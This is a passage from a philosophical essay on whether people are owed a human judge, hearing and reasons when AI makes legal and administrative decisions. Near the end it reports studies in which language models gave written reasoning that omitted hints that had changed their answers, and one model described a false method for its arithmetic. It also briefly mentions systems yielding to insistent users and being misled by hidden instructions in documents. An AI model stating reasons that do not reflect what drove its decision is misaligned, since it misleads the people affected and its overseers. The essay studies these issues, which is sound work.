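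Susienka extends this to citizens in general, drawing on the American philosopher John Dewey, who wrote in 1937 that democracy depends on people having a sense of "effective responsibility" for their society and starts to break down when they feel shut out. She cites a 2021 poll in which more than half of Europeans said they would support replacing some of their legislators with AI. She thinks the result should make us ask how people came to trust one another so little.

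This may be a good reason for a society to keep people in important decisions, but it gives the person being judged no claim of her own. A defendant could fairly object to receiving a worse decision so that judges could stay in practice. Society could also keep its judges in practice without having them decide every case. The freedom that Susienka values has a noble history, but all-white juries in the American South also used it to acquit white men who had murdered Black people. The argument is also in tension with her willingness to let people choose an AI judge. If many defendants chose one, human judges would lose the practice she wants them to have.

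Tamez and Symons, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Dignity of the Judiciary* (2026), are also concerned about the decider, but for a different reason. They distinguish the intrinsic dignity that every human being has from social dignity, which comes from a person's standing and roles. Others can fail to honour someone's intrinsic dignity, but nothing can reduce it. They think most worries about AI and dignity are about social dignity, which can rise and fall.

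Tamez and Symons illustrate the point with an appellate judge called Cynthia, who is walking to lunch when a stranger who doesn't know she is a judge spits near her feet. He violates the respect that members of a community owe each other, but he doesn't damage her dignity as a judge, which depends on the robes, the courtroom and people knowing who she is. Judges must also keep earning that dignity through their conduct, especially by weighing cases carefully and giving reasons. Tamez and Symons fear that judges who merely oversee a machine's output will stop doing what earned them respect.

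Despite this, they do not want to keep AI out of the courts. They would let a program work like a law clerk, finding material and drafting memos, and leave the decision to the judge. They doubt it could ever serve as a colleague, because a judge can ignore its advice, whereas a colleague she trusts would press her to think again.

Susienka thinks that deciders who hand over their judgment lose something as moral agents, while Tamez and Symons think they lose standing. It is less obvious why the rest of us should care about a judge's standing. Tamez and Symons say that it supports public trust and makes people more willing to accept rulings they dislike, but that is an instrumental reason. They admit that it could even be good for some social roles to lose dignity. They also consider the objection that fairer results and fewer people in prison would be worth some loss of status. They reply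 partly that today's tools do not bring large enough benefits to justify that loss, a reply that would fail if the tools became good enough. They add that human oversight protects defendants by letting them question what happens and object to it. That is a better reason, but it concerns the defendant's chance to be heard more than the judge's dignity.

Susienka's main argument is consistent with Tamez and Symons's claim that technology cannot affect intrinsic dignity, because she never says that a machine decision reduces a defendant's worth. She says that an institution can fail to respect that worth, and Tamez and Symons agree that this is possible.

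### A judge who could be judged

Susienka's argument requires a particular attitude in the person who decides. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, begin instead from the equal standing of citizens in a democracy. They want a lasting defence of human judgment, because they expect the one based on catching machines' errors to weaken as technology improves.

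Brennan-Marquez and Henderson propose that people who make decisions should be open to the same kind of decision themselves, so that the judge and the person judged could, in a meaningful sense, change places. A juror who convicts someone of theft, for example, could one day stand trial for theft under the same law. She may think "there but for the grace of God go I", and the verdict becomes something that citizens impose on themselves. The same verdict from a ruler above the law would be correct but would lack this feature. They suggest that the legal system will be ready for robot judges when it also has robot defendants. They also argue that the possibility of changing places explains some of the jury's central features and is one of the best reasons for keeping it, though they do not claim that juries came into being for this reason.

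This argument improves on Susienka's because it does not depend on what the juror feels. A bored juror is just as liable to prosecution as a compassionate one. The argument also explains why a human decider is not always enough, since a dictator is human but is not liable to prosecution as a juror is.

However, many human judges apply rules that could never be applied to them. A judge who is a citizen may order a foreigner's deportation, although no court could deport her. A juvenile court judge is too old to be a defendant there. If the judge and the person judged must be able to trade places, these judges should not decide such cases, and few people would accept that.

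A defender could relax the condition and require only that the judge be someone who might have been in the other person's position. She could have been born in another country, and she was once a child. This still excludes machines, but the argument now depends on the judge and the foreigner both being human beings whose lives could have gone otherwise, rather than on their living under the same rule. That is close to Susienka's idea of shared vulnerability, and it again raises the question of whether the judge actually thinks of the other person in this way.

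In *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023) accepts that human judges must meet the role-reversibility condition. But he argues that the condition is a means to other ends, and that a system with AI judges might achieve those ends differently. If so, democracy may not require AI judges to meet it.

One purpose of reversible roles, in which judge and judged can change places, is to discourage people in power from imposing burdens that they and their friends will never have to bear. A machine has no friends to protect, and if legislators, officials and the people who built it all had to appear before it like everyone else, no citizen would stand above another. Citizens would still govern themselves, because they would have chosen both the laws and the machine. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson could reply that changing places is part of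 what equality between judge and judged means, so nothing else can replace it. But that equality seems important because a judge is a person with power over another person, and when no person has that power, it is less clear who would be the defendant's superior.

Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) later added a further reason in *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, arguing that role-reversibility makes mercy easier. They believe that a humane legal system needs mercy and that nobody could automate mercy, even in principle.

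A judge who can imagine herself in the dock may be readier to spare the person who is there, though legislators can also write some leniency into the law. Tasioulas, in *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*, gives the example of sentencing guidelines that treat an offender's repentance as a reason for a lighter sentence. A program could apply a rule like that if it could tell who had repented, but it might be unable to let someone off out of sympathy when every rule requires punishment. Not everyone wants judges to do that. Tasioulas defends mercy, but reports that Kant thought it the greatest injustice to show mercy to offenders, except in very narrow circumstances. People who take their idea of dignity from Kant therefore cannot rely on him to support this kind of mercy. Mercy that depends on the judge's feelings also gives other defendants reason to complain if they did the same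 thing but met a judge in a harsher mood.

### Reciprocity and solidarity

Tasioulas's own argument from equality concerns the rule of law. He chooses a narrow conception of it, to make the case for machines as strong as possible. The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller listed eight requirements: laws should be general, public, clear, consistent, stable, possible to obey and not retroactive, and officials should act in accordance with them. Machines might seem especially good at meeting the last requirement. Tasioulas cites a study of American asylum cases in which one judge admitted five per cent of applicants and another 88 per cent, although the authorities had assigned the applications at random. A program would at least give identical applicants the same answer.

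Tasioulas argues that something would still be missing because, in his view, the rule of law mainly serves people's rational autonomy, their capacity to step back from what they want, weigh the reasons for and against an action, and decide. A shopkeeper reads the tax law and plans her business by it. The judge who later hears her case has also committed herself to that law, and applies it. Both use this capacity to reason from the same rules, and each treats the other as someone who has it. Tasioulas calls this mutual recognition between people who can reason "reciprocity".

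This reciprocity is visible in a trial, where the parties argue that they kept to the law and the judge can show in her reasons that she took their arguments into account. Tasioulas finds it both among human beings, who try to act on good reasons whatever country they come from, and among members of a political community, who do so under their own law. A tourist on trial abroad shares no citizenship with his judge but can still have reciprocity with her as a human being. Juries extend the relationship by giving ordinary citizens a share in judging.

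In his 2022 essay, Tasioulas compares a robot judge with a program that diagnoses cancer. A patient may not care whether a person or a machine made the diagnosis, as long as it is accurate. But he thinks having a robot sentence a criminal would sacrifice the reciprocity among fellow citizens, even if the robot were less biased than a human judge. In Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective* interview, he speaks of the "reciprocity and solidarity" that are possible when one human being judges another. He compares this with trial by jury, which people support even if a panel of experts would decide better. He therefore understands the right to a human decision mainly as a right to have a human decide in the first place, not as a right to appeal to one afterwards.

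Susienka's grouping of doctors with judges is compatible with Tasioulas's view of medicine, because a diagnosis is a finding of fact and her concern is with the later decision about what to do for a particular patient. Tasioulas himself uses a medical example from Plato's *Laws* to explain what is wrong with machine judges. Plato describes slave doctors who rush from one sick slave to another, prescribe by trial and error, and explain nothing. The doctors who treat free citizens talk to the patient and his friends, learn from them, and begin treatment only once he consents. Tasioulas thinks a machine trained on many past cases resembles the slave doctor.

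Plato's example shows that how a doctor treats a patient matters, as well as whether he cures him. It does not show that having a human doctor secures the better kind of treatment, since both doctors are human and the slaves still receive the worse kind.

It is also unclear how much reciprocity a society would lose by automating its judges. Legislators would still write laws for citizens who can reason, citizens would still plan their lives by them, and the officials who ran the machine could still be committed to applying the law faithfully. The relationship would become more distant, because nobody would exercise that commitment in the shopkeeper's case. It is hard to establish by argument how much that distance matters, and Tasioulas does not claim to have measured it. He says that reciprocity has value in itself but that better results might outweigh it. He also says that it can lose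 its value, perhaps completely, if the decisions regularly depart from the law or the law is grossly unjust. So even on his account, the value of reciprocity depends partly on good results.

His appeal to solidarity is less developed. He asks how it would feel to live in a world where machines with no share in human solidarity judged our deepest interests. Many people would hate it. But someone whom a court had treated with indifference might wonder how much solidarity she would lose if a machine judged her instead.

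### Judges who show no recognition

All these arguments compare a machine with a human judge who does the job well. Real officials may have dozens of cases to get through in a day and little time to think about what each means for the person involved. Some also treat people badly. Tamez and Symons report that Richard Posner, a well-known American appeals judge, retired partly because he was unhappy with his colleagues' often disdainful treatment of people who represented themselves in court.

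Susienka would say that such judges also fail to give people the recognition they are due. That is consistent, but it means that people with a right to a human decision will often not get what she thinks they deserve. A human decider is at most necessary for recognition, and to secure it the right would have to require much more than a human decider.

Tasioulas anticipates the objection that he compares machines with idealized judges. He replies that human judging is valuable because it at least makes reciprocity possible, along with the explanation and answerability he also values, and that this gives people something to hope for. Christof Heyns made a similar appeal to hope on behalf of soldiers' victims. It was weak where the soldier was too far away to hear anyone, but it is stronger in a courtroom. A defendant whose judge sneers at her can say that the judge owed her better, and people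 will understand what she means because the judge could have behaved differently. In making that complaint, she treats the judge as someone capable of recognizing her.

Yet the same capacity allows a judge to insult her. Only someone who can respect people can hold them in contempt, so a machine that cannot give recognition cannot show contempt either. An applicant who expects contempt from her local office might therefore sensibly prefer a machine. Susienka answers that turning to machines because people treat each other badly means giving up on our potential to do better and our responsibility to try. This has some force as advice to a government considering replacing its staff, but it offers little to an applicant who has to deal with that office now.

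Recognition may also depend on convention, as Sparrow's argument about autonomous weapons did. Courts show that they take a case seriously partly through robes, formal language and ceremony, which convey seriousness because people have learned to read them that way. Bank clerks used to refuse withdrawals in person, but few people now feel insulted when a cash machine does so. People might come to accept machine sentencing in the same way.

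Recognition respect cannot be entirely a matter of convention. A judge who decided cases by tossing a coin would fail to give defendants proper weight, even in a society that considered the coin toss a great honour. But the coin toss is wrong because it ignores everything about the defendant, which a good machine would not do. Being seen and taken seriously by an equal is the part of recognition that only a person can provide, and it seems to depend more on what people understand a procedure to mean.

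Susienka fears that widespread machine decisions would gradually warp how we see ourselves and one another. She could therefore say that people who no longer minded such decisions would still be harmed, because they would have learned to expect less from each other. That is possible, since people do get used to bad treatment. But to show that it had happened, she would need a reason to think that these people were missing something they ought to have, and that reason would have to be independent of the fact that people mind machine decisions now.

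### A machine that could recognize people

Susienka considers the objection that her argument begs the question by assuming that machines are not agents. She grants that many AI systems have the rudiments of agency, because they pursue goals and respond to their surroundings. But she denies that they can take moral responsibility, because they lack self-consciousness, emotion and the human vulnerability that can give rise to compassion. She sees no reason to expect greater autonomy to change this. She also warns that people, who already grow attached to chatbots, could come to believe that a machine recognized them when it did not.

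Susienka's argument would not necessarily fail if a machine could make moral judgments. Suppose a future machine understood what prison would mean to a defendant and took responsibility for sending him there. She says we would still have to ask whether people should hand their responsibilities to something that lacks the obligations human beings have to each other.

This reply is weaker than her others. A judge who first meets a defendant on the morning of his trial has no history with him. The judge owes him justice and respect because of the office. If a machine could bear moral weight, it is not clear why appointing it to the same office would not give it the same duties. Tasioulas's political form of reciprocity might supply an answer, since the machine would not be a fellow citizen, but a judge who tries a tourist is not the tourist's fellow citizen either. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson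 would accept the machine on the condition that it could also stand trial.

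## Being heard by a person

A defendant may not care what the judge feels about her as long as she gets to put her side of the case. Lawyers call the rule that protects this *audi alteram partem*, Latin for "hear the other side". In the eighteenth century, Cambridge University stripped the classical scholar Richard Bentley of his degrees without hearing him. One of the judges in the case remarked that even God had called on Adam to make his defence before sentencing him.

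A hearing lets the person affected put facts and arguments to the decider before the decision is final. God already knew what Adam had done, so hearing him could not have made the sentence more accurate, and Adam was still punished. If God was right to hear him anyway, hearings must have some value apart from preventing errors, and that value would remain under the equal-accuracy assumption.

### What a hearing gives someone who loses

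In *Formal and Associational Aims in Procedural Due Process* (1977), the American constitutional lawyer Frank Michelman considered why someone whom an institution is about to harm may want an explanation and a chance to discuss the decision. Both might help her change the result. But Michelman thought that taking part in the decision can matter even when it goes as badly as possible and nothing she said influenced it. He connected this with her relationship with the institution, which can be important even where she has no legal right to what is at stake. For example, a teacher whose college declines to renew her contract may feel that the college owed her a conversation, even if she had no right to another year.

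In his 1981 article *Administrative Due Process: The Quest for a Dignitary Theory*, the administrative law scholar Jerry Mashaw sought an alternative to the US Supreme Court's approach, which he had criticised for valuing procedures only as a way of making decisions more accurate. He began from the fact that people distinguish between losing and being treated unfairly. He admitted that this distinction might be an illusion, because people who want a better result often present this as a demand for fair procedure. In a passage that Huq quotes, Mashaw traces the value of taking part to our "need to explain and justify our actions", and argues that losing the chance to do so denies our self-worth.

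T.R.S. Allan, a public lawyer at Cambridge, put more weight on citizenship in *Procedural Fairness and the Duty of Respect* (1998). As Huq reports the argument, people who take part in a legal process exercise their moral responsibility as equal citizens, and the law's moral claim to their allegiance rests on this. In a criminal court, for example, the state expects a convicted person to accept its judgment as well as submit to it, and this expectation is more reasonable if she had a chance to argue about what the law required of her.

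The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron (2009) also starts from the law, proposing in his Tanner Lectures that we treat dignity first as a legal idea and not assume that lawyers borrowed it from moral philosophy. His book *Dignity, Rank, and Rights* explains dignity as a high social rank that once belonged to aristocrats and now belongs to everyone. For example, English peers could once insist on a trial before the House of Lords, while today any defendant can expect the court to take his side of the story seriously.

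Waldron discusses hearings and argument under separate headings in *Law, Dignity and Self-Control*, a draft of his second lecture. His article *How Law Protects Dignity* (2012) makes the difference clearer. A person has a point of view and can explain herself, he writes there, so applying a rule to her is unlike deciding what to do about a rabid animal or a dilapidated house. That is a reason to hear her. He also thinks the law encourages argument, because it treats people as able to respond intelligently to its demands. They can dispute what a rule means as well as whether they broke it.

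A sham hearing is a good test of these accounts. Suppose a judge has made up her mind before the trial and hides it well. She nods, takes notes and thanks the defendant, who goes to prison satisfied that he had his say. He has still lost something, even if he never finds out, because he played no real part in the decision and the court treated him as though he had nothing to say. So a hearing's value to the loser cannot lie only in that satisfaction. It also depends on having a decider who would have decided differently if the loser had offered a good enough reason. Adam had such a decider too, since God would presumably have let him off if he had had a defence.

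### Two supreme courts

Courts have relied on reasons like these, usually alongside reasons about accuracy. The most famous American example is the Supreme Court's *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), a case brought by twenty New Yorkers whose welfare payments officials had stopped or were about to stop. Juan DeJesus, who lost his payments for refusing counselling for drug addiction, disputed the facts and said he did not use drugs. Altagracia Guzman, who was in danger of losing hers for refusing to help the city sue her estranged husband, argued that the policy did not apply to the facts of her case.

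After the suits began, the city let recipients send a written statement to a senior official before their payments stopped, but they could not appear before him. The U.S. Supreme Court held that this was not enough, because most recipients lacked the education to write effectively. Unlike speaking, writing also did not let a recipient "mold his argument to the issues the decision maker appears to regard as important". Recipients could not rely on their caseworkers to present their side either, because the caseworkers had usually gathered the facts against them.

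The *Goldberg* opinion mentions dignity, but mostly to explain why the country provides welfare. It gives the hearing "one function only", to protect people from losing benefits by mistake. The case is therefore better evidence of how a hearing works than of its value to someone who rightly loses. Justice Black, dissenting, complained that the majority had merely applied its own view of fairness, and that the government would have to keep paying people it owed nothing.

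The UK Supreme Court went further in *Osborn v Parole Board* (2013), a case about three prisoners whom the board had refused to hear in person. One of them, James Reilly, was serving a life sentence for robbing a post office and trying to rob another. In 2009 the board decided on paper not to release him or recommend a move to an open prison, partly because of his disciplinary record. His solicitors replied that the charge of attempted assault concerned a sock he had flicked towards a prison officer, and that he had taken the knife found in his possession from another prisoner to prevent an incident. The board still refused to see him. It gave him a hearing in 2011 and turned him down again.

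Reilly therefore lost both with and without a hearing, but the court still ruled in 2013 that the board had treated him unfairly. Lord Reed, who gave the judgment, rejected some lower judges' view that a hearing matters only if it helps the board decide. He retold the story of Adam and quoted Waldron's comparison with the rabid animal. Administrative Law Matters' *The Basis of Fairness in Administrative Law* explains that he gave two further reasons for fair procedures: they respect the dignity of the people affected, and they help keep officials within the law. He acknowledged that people resent having no say, but he wanted to start with why they resent it, which is that respect for a person requires letting her take part.

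Lord Reed qualified this by saying that the prisoner must have something relevant to contribute, and much of his judgment is about how hearings improve the assessment of risk. He quoted a psychiatrist on the board who found that evidence given in person could reverse her preliminary view of a case. But a prisoner does not have to show that he is likely to succeed. The hearing may be his only way of showing that he has a case, so requiring him to prove it beforehand would be circular.

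In response to the ruling, the Parole Board's *Practice Guidance for Referring Cases to Oral Hearings* (2013) told members that they might now have to hold a hearing even where settling a dispute would have "no material effect on the outcome". But two years later Parliament told judges reviewing official decisions that they should generally refuse a remedy if the unfairness was highly unlikely to have made a significant difference. English law therefore gives serious but insecure support to the idea that a hearing has value even for someone who would have lost anyway.

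### From a hearing to a human listener

All these people wanted a chance to speak to the humans who were already deciding their cases. Officials stopped DeJesus's payments, and members of the Parole Board turned Reilly down. So someone can have a human decision without a hearing. A hearing may also be possible without a human decision, if a machine can listen.

Michelman, Mashaw and Allan wrote when only people could conduct a hearing, so they had little reason to ask whether the listener must be human, and their arguments do not settle the question. The comparison with the rabid animal is about the person who speaks. It requires only that the decider pay attention to her point of view and respect her as someone who has one. In the story of Adam, the judge is God rather than a human being, but he is assumed to understand Adam. This suggests that a defender of human listeners should look for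 something about understanding that machines lack.

A defender might argue instead that an official who spends half an hour with an applicant shows her that the office takes her seriously, because he could have spent that time on something else. A program can talk to thousands of applicants at once, so talking to any one of them takes up almost none of its capacity. This argument has some force, since people value a visit from a busy friend partly because the friend is busy. But an office could also show that it took applicants seriously by spending the same money on a much better program, or on more housing. And an official who gives an applicant four minutes at the end of a long day shows her that he thinks she is worth little of his time.

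### Recording, responding and uptake

To say whether a machine can give someone a hearing, we need to separate three things a listener might do. He can record what she says in the file, respond to it by answering her points or asking about them, or give it uptake. The philosopher J. L. Austin used "uptake" for a hearer's grasp of what a speaker is doing with his words, such as giving a warning. In a hearing, uptake also requires the listener to understand what she says as a reason and be ready to change his mind because of it.

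Reilly got the first two. The board had his solicitors' letter, and in its reply it conceded that "individual adjudications may have explanations" but insisted that he still had work to do on his use of violence. However, prison staff and experts who knew about the disciplinary charges had written the reports recommending that he stay where he was. The board answered Reilly's explanation without letting it affect anything, and never considered in its reply whether those staff and experts might have advised something else if they had accepted his account of the sock and the knife.

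A hearing requires recording, response and uptake. Recording alone is not enough, since a locked box for complaints can do that. Response is necessary because, as the U.S. Supreme Court reasoned in *Goldberg*, a claimant has to guess which of her points matter unless the decider tells her what is troubling him. But a response without uptake is not enough either, which was the problem with the sham trial.

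In 2020, Huq noted that an automated decision seemed impermeable to the reasons people offered. This fairly described the programs he had in mind, which sort people by a fixed set of characteristics. If such a program had no field for a hospital stay, an applicant could not tell it that she had been in hospital. A present-day conversational system, by contrast, can take an explanation in the applicant's own words, ask what she means and tell her which document would help. It can do this in her first language, at any hour, and keep a complete record. For someone who finds it hard to write a formal statement, this may be closer to what the court wanted in *Goldberg* than the procedure New York had offered.

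Whether a conversational system gives an applicant uptake depends first on how the institution has set it up. Suppose a housing office lets applicants talk to such a system, while a separate scoring program makes the decision and never receives what they said. However well the system converses, nothing an applicant tells it can help her, so she would be better off with a form that somebody read. If she is refused, the system may even give her a fluent explanation that has little to do with how the scoring program reached its decision.

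If the system does have the power to change the result, we can test part of its uptake by varying what people say to it. The result should change if an applicant explains that the criminal record belongs to someone with a different date of birth and the system confirms this, but not because she flatters the system, repeats herself or has learned which phrases work. Conversational systems can follow an unusual explanation well, but they also tend to give way to users who insist, which isn't uptake, and hidden instructions in a document can mislead them. Human deciders have this problem too, since tears or a good accent can sway them when they shouldn't.

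A system that reliably passed such tests would be ready to change its decision for good reasons and not for bad ones, but it might still not understand them as reasons. Some philosophers think that understanding consists largely in this kind of reliable behaviour, while others think it takes a mind that knows what hospitals and evictions mean to people who go through them. An applicant whose excuse is that her mother was dying may want a listener who knows what that is like. The right to a hearing cannot settle this disagreement, but it does show that a defender of human listeners has to rest her case on understanding, and not on the claim that machines only record or cannot answer back.

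Many offices will probably have a program take down what applicants say and an official decide from its summary. A person would then decide the applicant's case, but would hear her side only secondhand. The U.S. Supreme Court objected to a similar arrangement in which a caseworker was the go-between. A program might be more neutral than a caseworker who had built the case against her. But she still could not see what was worrying the official or adjust what she said in response, so if a hearing matters, the official needs to hear her directly.

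### Lawyers, general rules and baffling courts

Huq doubts that the interest in taking part can justify a right to a human decision. He begins with how the law treats that interest now. He thinks that if the law ignores an interest in similar situations and nobody seriously objects, we have some reason to doubt that the interest is important, though he does not think current law proves what people are owed.

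Huq's best example is the American right to a lawyer. He concludes that the law here protects the freedom to choose an agent, not personal involvement. Most defendants use the right to have somebody else speak for them, although it looks like a right to take part for its own sake because courts protect a defendant's choice of lawyer even when that choice does not improve the outcome. Defendants may represent themselves, but only within formal rules that keep the judge at a distance and that they will probably not understand.

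A person can be heard through a lawyer, but it doesn't follow that it makes no difference who listens. The client picks the lawyer, tells him what she wants to say and can dismiss him if he says something else, so speaking through him is still a way of being heard. She has no such control over a listener that the state picks. In *Goldberg*, the U.S. Supreme Court treated legal help as part of what makes a hearing worth having, and would not let a caseworker speak for the person instead. American federal judges must also let a defendant speak for himself before they sentence him, even if his lawyer has just spoken, which suggests that one purpose of the rule is to let him take part.

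The law also gives nobody a right to a personal hearing on a general rule, however much it affects them. Huq cites *Bi-Metallic*, a 1915 case in which Colorado had raised the valuation of all taxable property in Denver by forty per cent. The Supreme Court held that the owners had no right to individual hearings, although seven years earlier it had required them for landowners whom the city was charging for paving a particular street. If a machine is more like a general rule than a judge, the people it classifies might have no right to individual hearings either.

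A program resembles a rule while its designers are deciding what it should count. But when the housing office uses it to refuse an applicant, the office is deciding about her in particular, on facts she may be able to correct. Huq accepts that at least some of the welfare and criminal justice decisions for which states now use these tools are clearly decisions about particular people. The case therefore helps more to explain what the hearing is about than to show that nobody is owed one. Applicants can expect a personal hearing on whether they missed a rent payment, but not on how much weight the program gives to a missed payment. Guzman's argument is harder to classify, because she accepted that there was a rule but denied that it covered someone in her position. A system that cannot consider arguments like hers treats the rule as settled on the very point she wants to dispute.

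Huq also compares people bewildered by an algorithm with ordinary defendants bewildered by a criminal court. He says the algorithm and the court are both black boxes for practical purposes, and he sees no real movement to simplify criminal procedure for its own sake. If dignity required people to understand what was happening to them, we would have to condemn most trials.

Perhaps we should condemn many of them. If a defendant cannot follow her own trial, that is a reason to explain it to her, and courts sometimes recognize this. The hearing in *Goldberg* had to suit the "capacities and circumstances" of the people who would use it, and Lord Reed thought it plainly unfair to rely on written papers to decide whether a prisoner with learning difficulties deserved a hearing when he could not deal with those papers. But Huq's comparison does weaken a careless version of the argument, in which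 any court with a human judge gives people a real hearing. A program that explained each step might leave a defendant less confused than the judge and lawyers do. Defenders of human listeners would then have to say that she was better off in the courtroom where she understood less, which would be hard to believe unless the judge gave her something besides understanding.

A hearing can also humiliate an applicant, because she often has to describe her debts, illness or marriage to an official, and a machine might spare her this. Mashaw counted both privacy and participation among the values a fair procedure should protect. But one person's wish for privacy is no reason to take the hearing away from those who want one.

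### The habit of wanting a person

Suppose an applicant has a good explanation of why she was refused and the means to correct any mistake, but still wants to talk to somebody. Huq points out that another program may explain a complex algorithm better than any official could, so explanation does not require a person. He calls what is left of her demand a "raw and unreasoned need for a human interlocutor". He suspects that this need depends on what people are used to, and that what now seems dehumanizing may seem ordinary to our children.

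He may be right about the children. But people can get used to bad treatment, and Lord Reed's judgment gives a reason to call it bad whether or not they mind. If letting someone speak is a matter of respect, her resentment at being refused is a response to a wrong, and that wrong could remain after the resentment faded.

This reply supports the right to a hearing more easily than the right to a human listener. Lord Reed could explain why people are right to resent not being listened to. To explain why someone is right to resent being heard by a machine, we would need to know what the machine failed to do. If it took account of everything she said, her only remaining complaint would be that it was a machine, and Huq's suspicion would look much more plausible. If it did not understand her, she would have a real grievance, even if a later generation no longer thought to complain about such treatment.

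### Asking for mercy

An applicant might also want to see a person because she hopes for mercy. She accepts that the decision was right, but thinks somebody who heard about her circumstances might soften its consequences. Huq replies that mercy is discretionary, so nobody has a right to it, and the hope for it is a poor basis for a right to anything else. Mercy is also increasingly rare in the criminal courts, where it belongs most naturally, and he finds it hard to see why anyone would begin reviving it in decisions made by algorithm.

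A person can have a right to ask for something without having a right to get it. A job applicant, for example, has no right to the job but may have a right to have the employer read her application. Reilly had no right to a place in an open prison, which the board could only recommend, but the court still held that the board should have listened to him. Similarly, although nobody can demand mercy, a person could have a right to put her circumstances to someone with the power to grant it, who could then refuse.

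How far this helps the case for a human decision depends on whether an institution has given anyone such a power, and at what stage they can use it. If a housing officer has no authority to waive a rule, an applicant will not get mercy by talking to him instead of a program. If somebody does have that authority, he can use it after a machine has decided, as Huq himself notes in passing. Someone who wants mercy therefore needs access to a person who can grant it, but a machine can still make the original decision.

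### What Huq concedes to Allan

Huq admits in a footnote that he is not sure he has a complete response to Allan. His objections rely on current American law. If Allan is making a claim about what would give the state a moral right to obedience, examples from one state's law cannot refute it, because that state might not meet the standard. A full answer would need a theory of when states are legitimate, which Huq does not offer. He says only that he is not persuaded, as a general matter, that a legitimate state must involve people personally in its deliberations.

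One reason to share his doubt is that most citizens never take part in a legal proceeding, yet the law seems to have as good a claim to their obedience as to anyone's. Allan could reply that those citizens have not yet been in dispute with the state. Once the state proposes to punish a woman or take away her income, it is dealing with her alone, and having voted in the last election does little to help her answer the charge.

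Even if Allan is right, his claim is about taking part, and a right to be heard by a person needs the further premise that a citizen must take part before a human being. His emphasis on equal citizens suggests an argument for that premise. When a citizen explains her conduct in court, she answers to the other people who live under the same law, and the judge hears her on their behalf. If a machine hears her and no person ever learns what she said, it is not clear that she has answered to her fellow citizens at all. This is the best argument for extending a right to be heard into a right to be heard by a person, because it does not depend on how well the machine converses or on whether she minds being heard by one.

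But if citizens could choose a machine to judge them, they could presumably also authorize it to hear them. A defender would have to explain why citizens can delegate hearing to an official but not to a program that an official supervises. That explanation is most likely to work for criminal trials, where the state condemns someone in the name of the public and expects her to accept the judgment. It is less convincing for a housing application, and it does not apply to a bank, which can refuse a loan without claiming anyone's allegiance.

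## Reasons: a decider who understands them and can answer for them

After a criminal court has heard a defendant, it usually tells him the reasons for his sentence. Suppose a judge sends a burglar to prison for two years. Her written reasons are that he broke in at night while a family was asleep upstairs, that he had a previous conviction for burglary, and that he deserved some credit for pleading guilty early. In the courtroom next door, an automated system sentences another man with an identical case to two years and prints the same reasons word for word.

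The second burglar could have several complaints that the first does not. He might doubt that the printed reasons had anything to do with his sentence. He might believe that a machine cannot understand why it is worse to burgle a house with people in it, and that his sentence therefore has no proper reason behind it, whatever reasons were printed. Or he might want somebody to answer for sending him to prison. A machine could resolve one of these complaints but not another. A simple program that added six months for a previous conviction could print the rule it had actually followed, but it would make no sense to blame the program if the rule was unjust.

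### Justifying a sentence and explaining what caused it

If someone asks why the judge gave the burglar two years in prison, one answer is his previous conviction, which is meant to count in favour of the sentence. A social scientist might answer instead that the judge is one of the harsher ones in the district, which may be true but doesn't show that the burglar should go to prison.

Tasioulas argues that courts owe people an answer of this second sort, based on law that they could have taken into account before they acted. Such an answer helps the burglar understand his sentence and challenge it if it is wrong. It can also reassure him that the judge chose a lawful sentence because it was lawful, not by chance.

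With many automated systems, nobody can give the burglar an explanation he could use. The owner may keep the program's workings secret, or they may be too technical for the burglar to follow, and sometimes even the engineers do not fully understand them. But Tasioulas thinks that even a clear and public explanation could be of the wrong kind. He describes a program that learned to tell wolves from huskies in pictures by checking for snow, and another, Lex Machina, which apparently predicts who will win American patent cases better than patent lawyers can, using facts such as the names of the judges and law firms. If a court decided cases with such a program, it could tell the loser exactly how the program had reached its result, but he would still not know why he ought to have lost.

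The sentencing system appears to avoid this problem, since its printed reasons are as good as the judge's. Tasioulas therefore asks whether those reasons helped to produce the sentence. If they did not, he calls them a rationalisation that is "causally inert", and he points out that in some cases a separate program writes the explanation. Eugene Volokh, an American law professor, asks only that the machine's reasons support its decision, whether or not they led to it. He would accept AI judges whose opinions persuaded a panel of expert lawyers at least as well as human judges' opinions do.

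The difference could matter a great deal to the burglar. Suppose the previous conviction belongs to another man with the same name. If it added to the sentence, correcting the record should make the sentence shorter. But if the system arrived at two years from his postcode and then composed reasons to fit, the correction might change the stated reasons and leave the sentence at two years. He would have spent his appeal attacking a reason that had no effect. He could fairly complain about this even if the system's sentences are on the whole as good as the judge's, because he needs to know what to contest in his own case.

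However, a human judge isn't the only remedy. Tasioulas suggests that an older type of program, which follows rules people can state in ordinary language, might be able to give a justification that actually produced its decision.

### Whether people and machines give their real reasons

Language models, the programs behind today's chatbots, can write a legal justification for almost anything, so it matters whether their stated reasons match what drives their answers. Chen, Benton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a particular answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the reasoning it wrote before answering mentioned the hint. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it about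 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 about 39 per cent. A sentencing system with the same fault might follow the prosecutor's recommendation and give reasons that never mention it.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues, also at Anthropic, examined how a model added 36 and 59. One part of its computation estimated the answer while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it had got the answer, the model described the method children learn at school, in which they carry the one. This explanation justified the answer, 95, but was a false account of how the model had reached it.

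Newer models have replaced the ones in these experiments, so the percentages may no longer be typical. But the experiments show that a model can give good reasons for a correct answer even when it reached that answer some other way.

People do this too. In an experiment that Johansson, Hall and colleagues published in 2005, participants chose the more attractive of two faces, and the experimenters then secretly swapped the photographs. Most participants failed to notice and explained why they preferred the face they had just turned down. Judges take more care over sentencing, but they may also be wrong about their own reasons. Some researchers have found that judges are harsher when they have not had lunch, although others dispute the finding. Kristina Stern, an Australian appeal judge, writes in *Commentary on John Tasioulas* that where politicians put pressure on the courts, even a well-intentioned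 judge's reasons may not reflect everything that led to the decision.

Tasioulas accepts that this needs investigating, but warns against concluding that we should trust an algorithm's hidden logic as much as our own minds. He thinks our shared human nature helps us interpret one another. It probably does. The burglar can guess, for example, that a judge who has recently been burgled may be hard on him. But a judge also knows what reasons a fair-minded person would give, and can write those down instead of the real ones.

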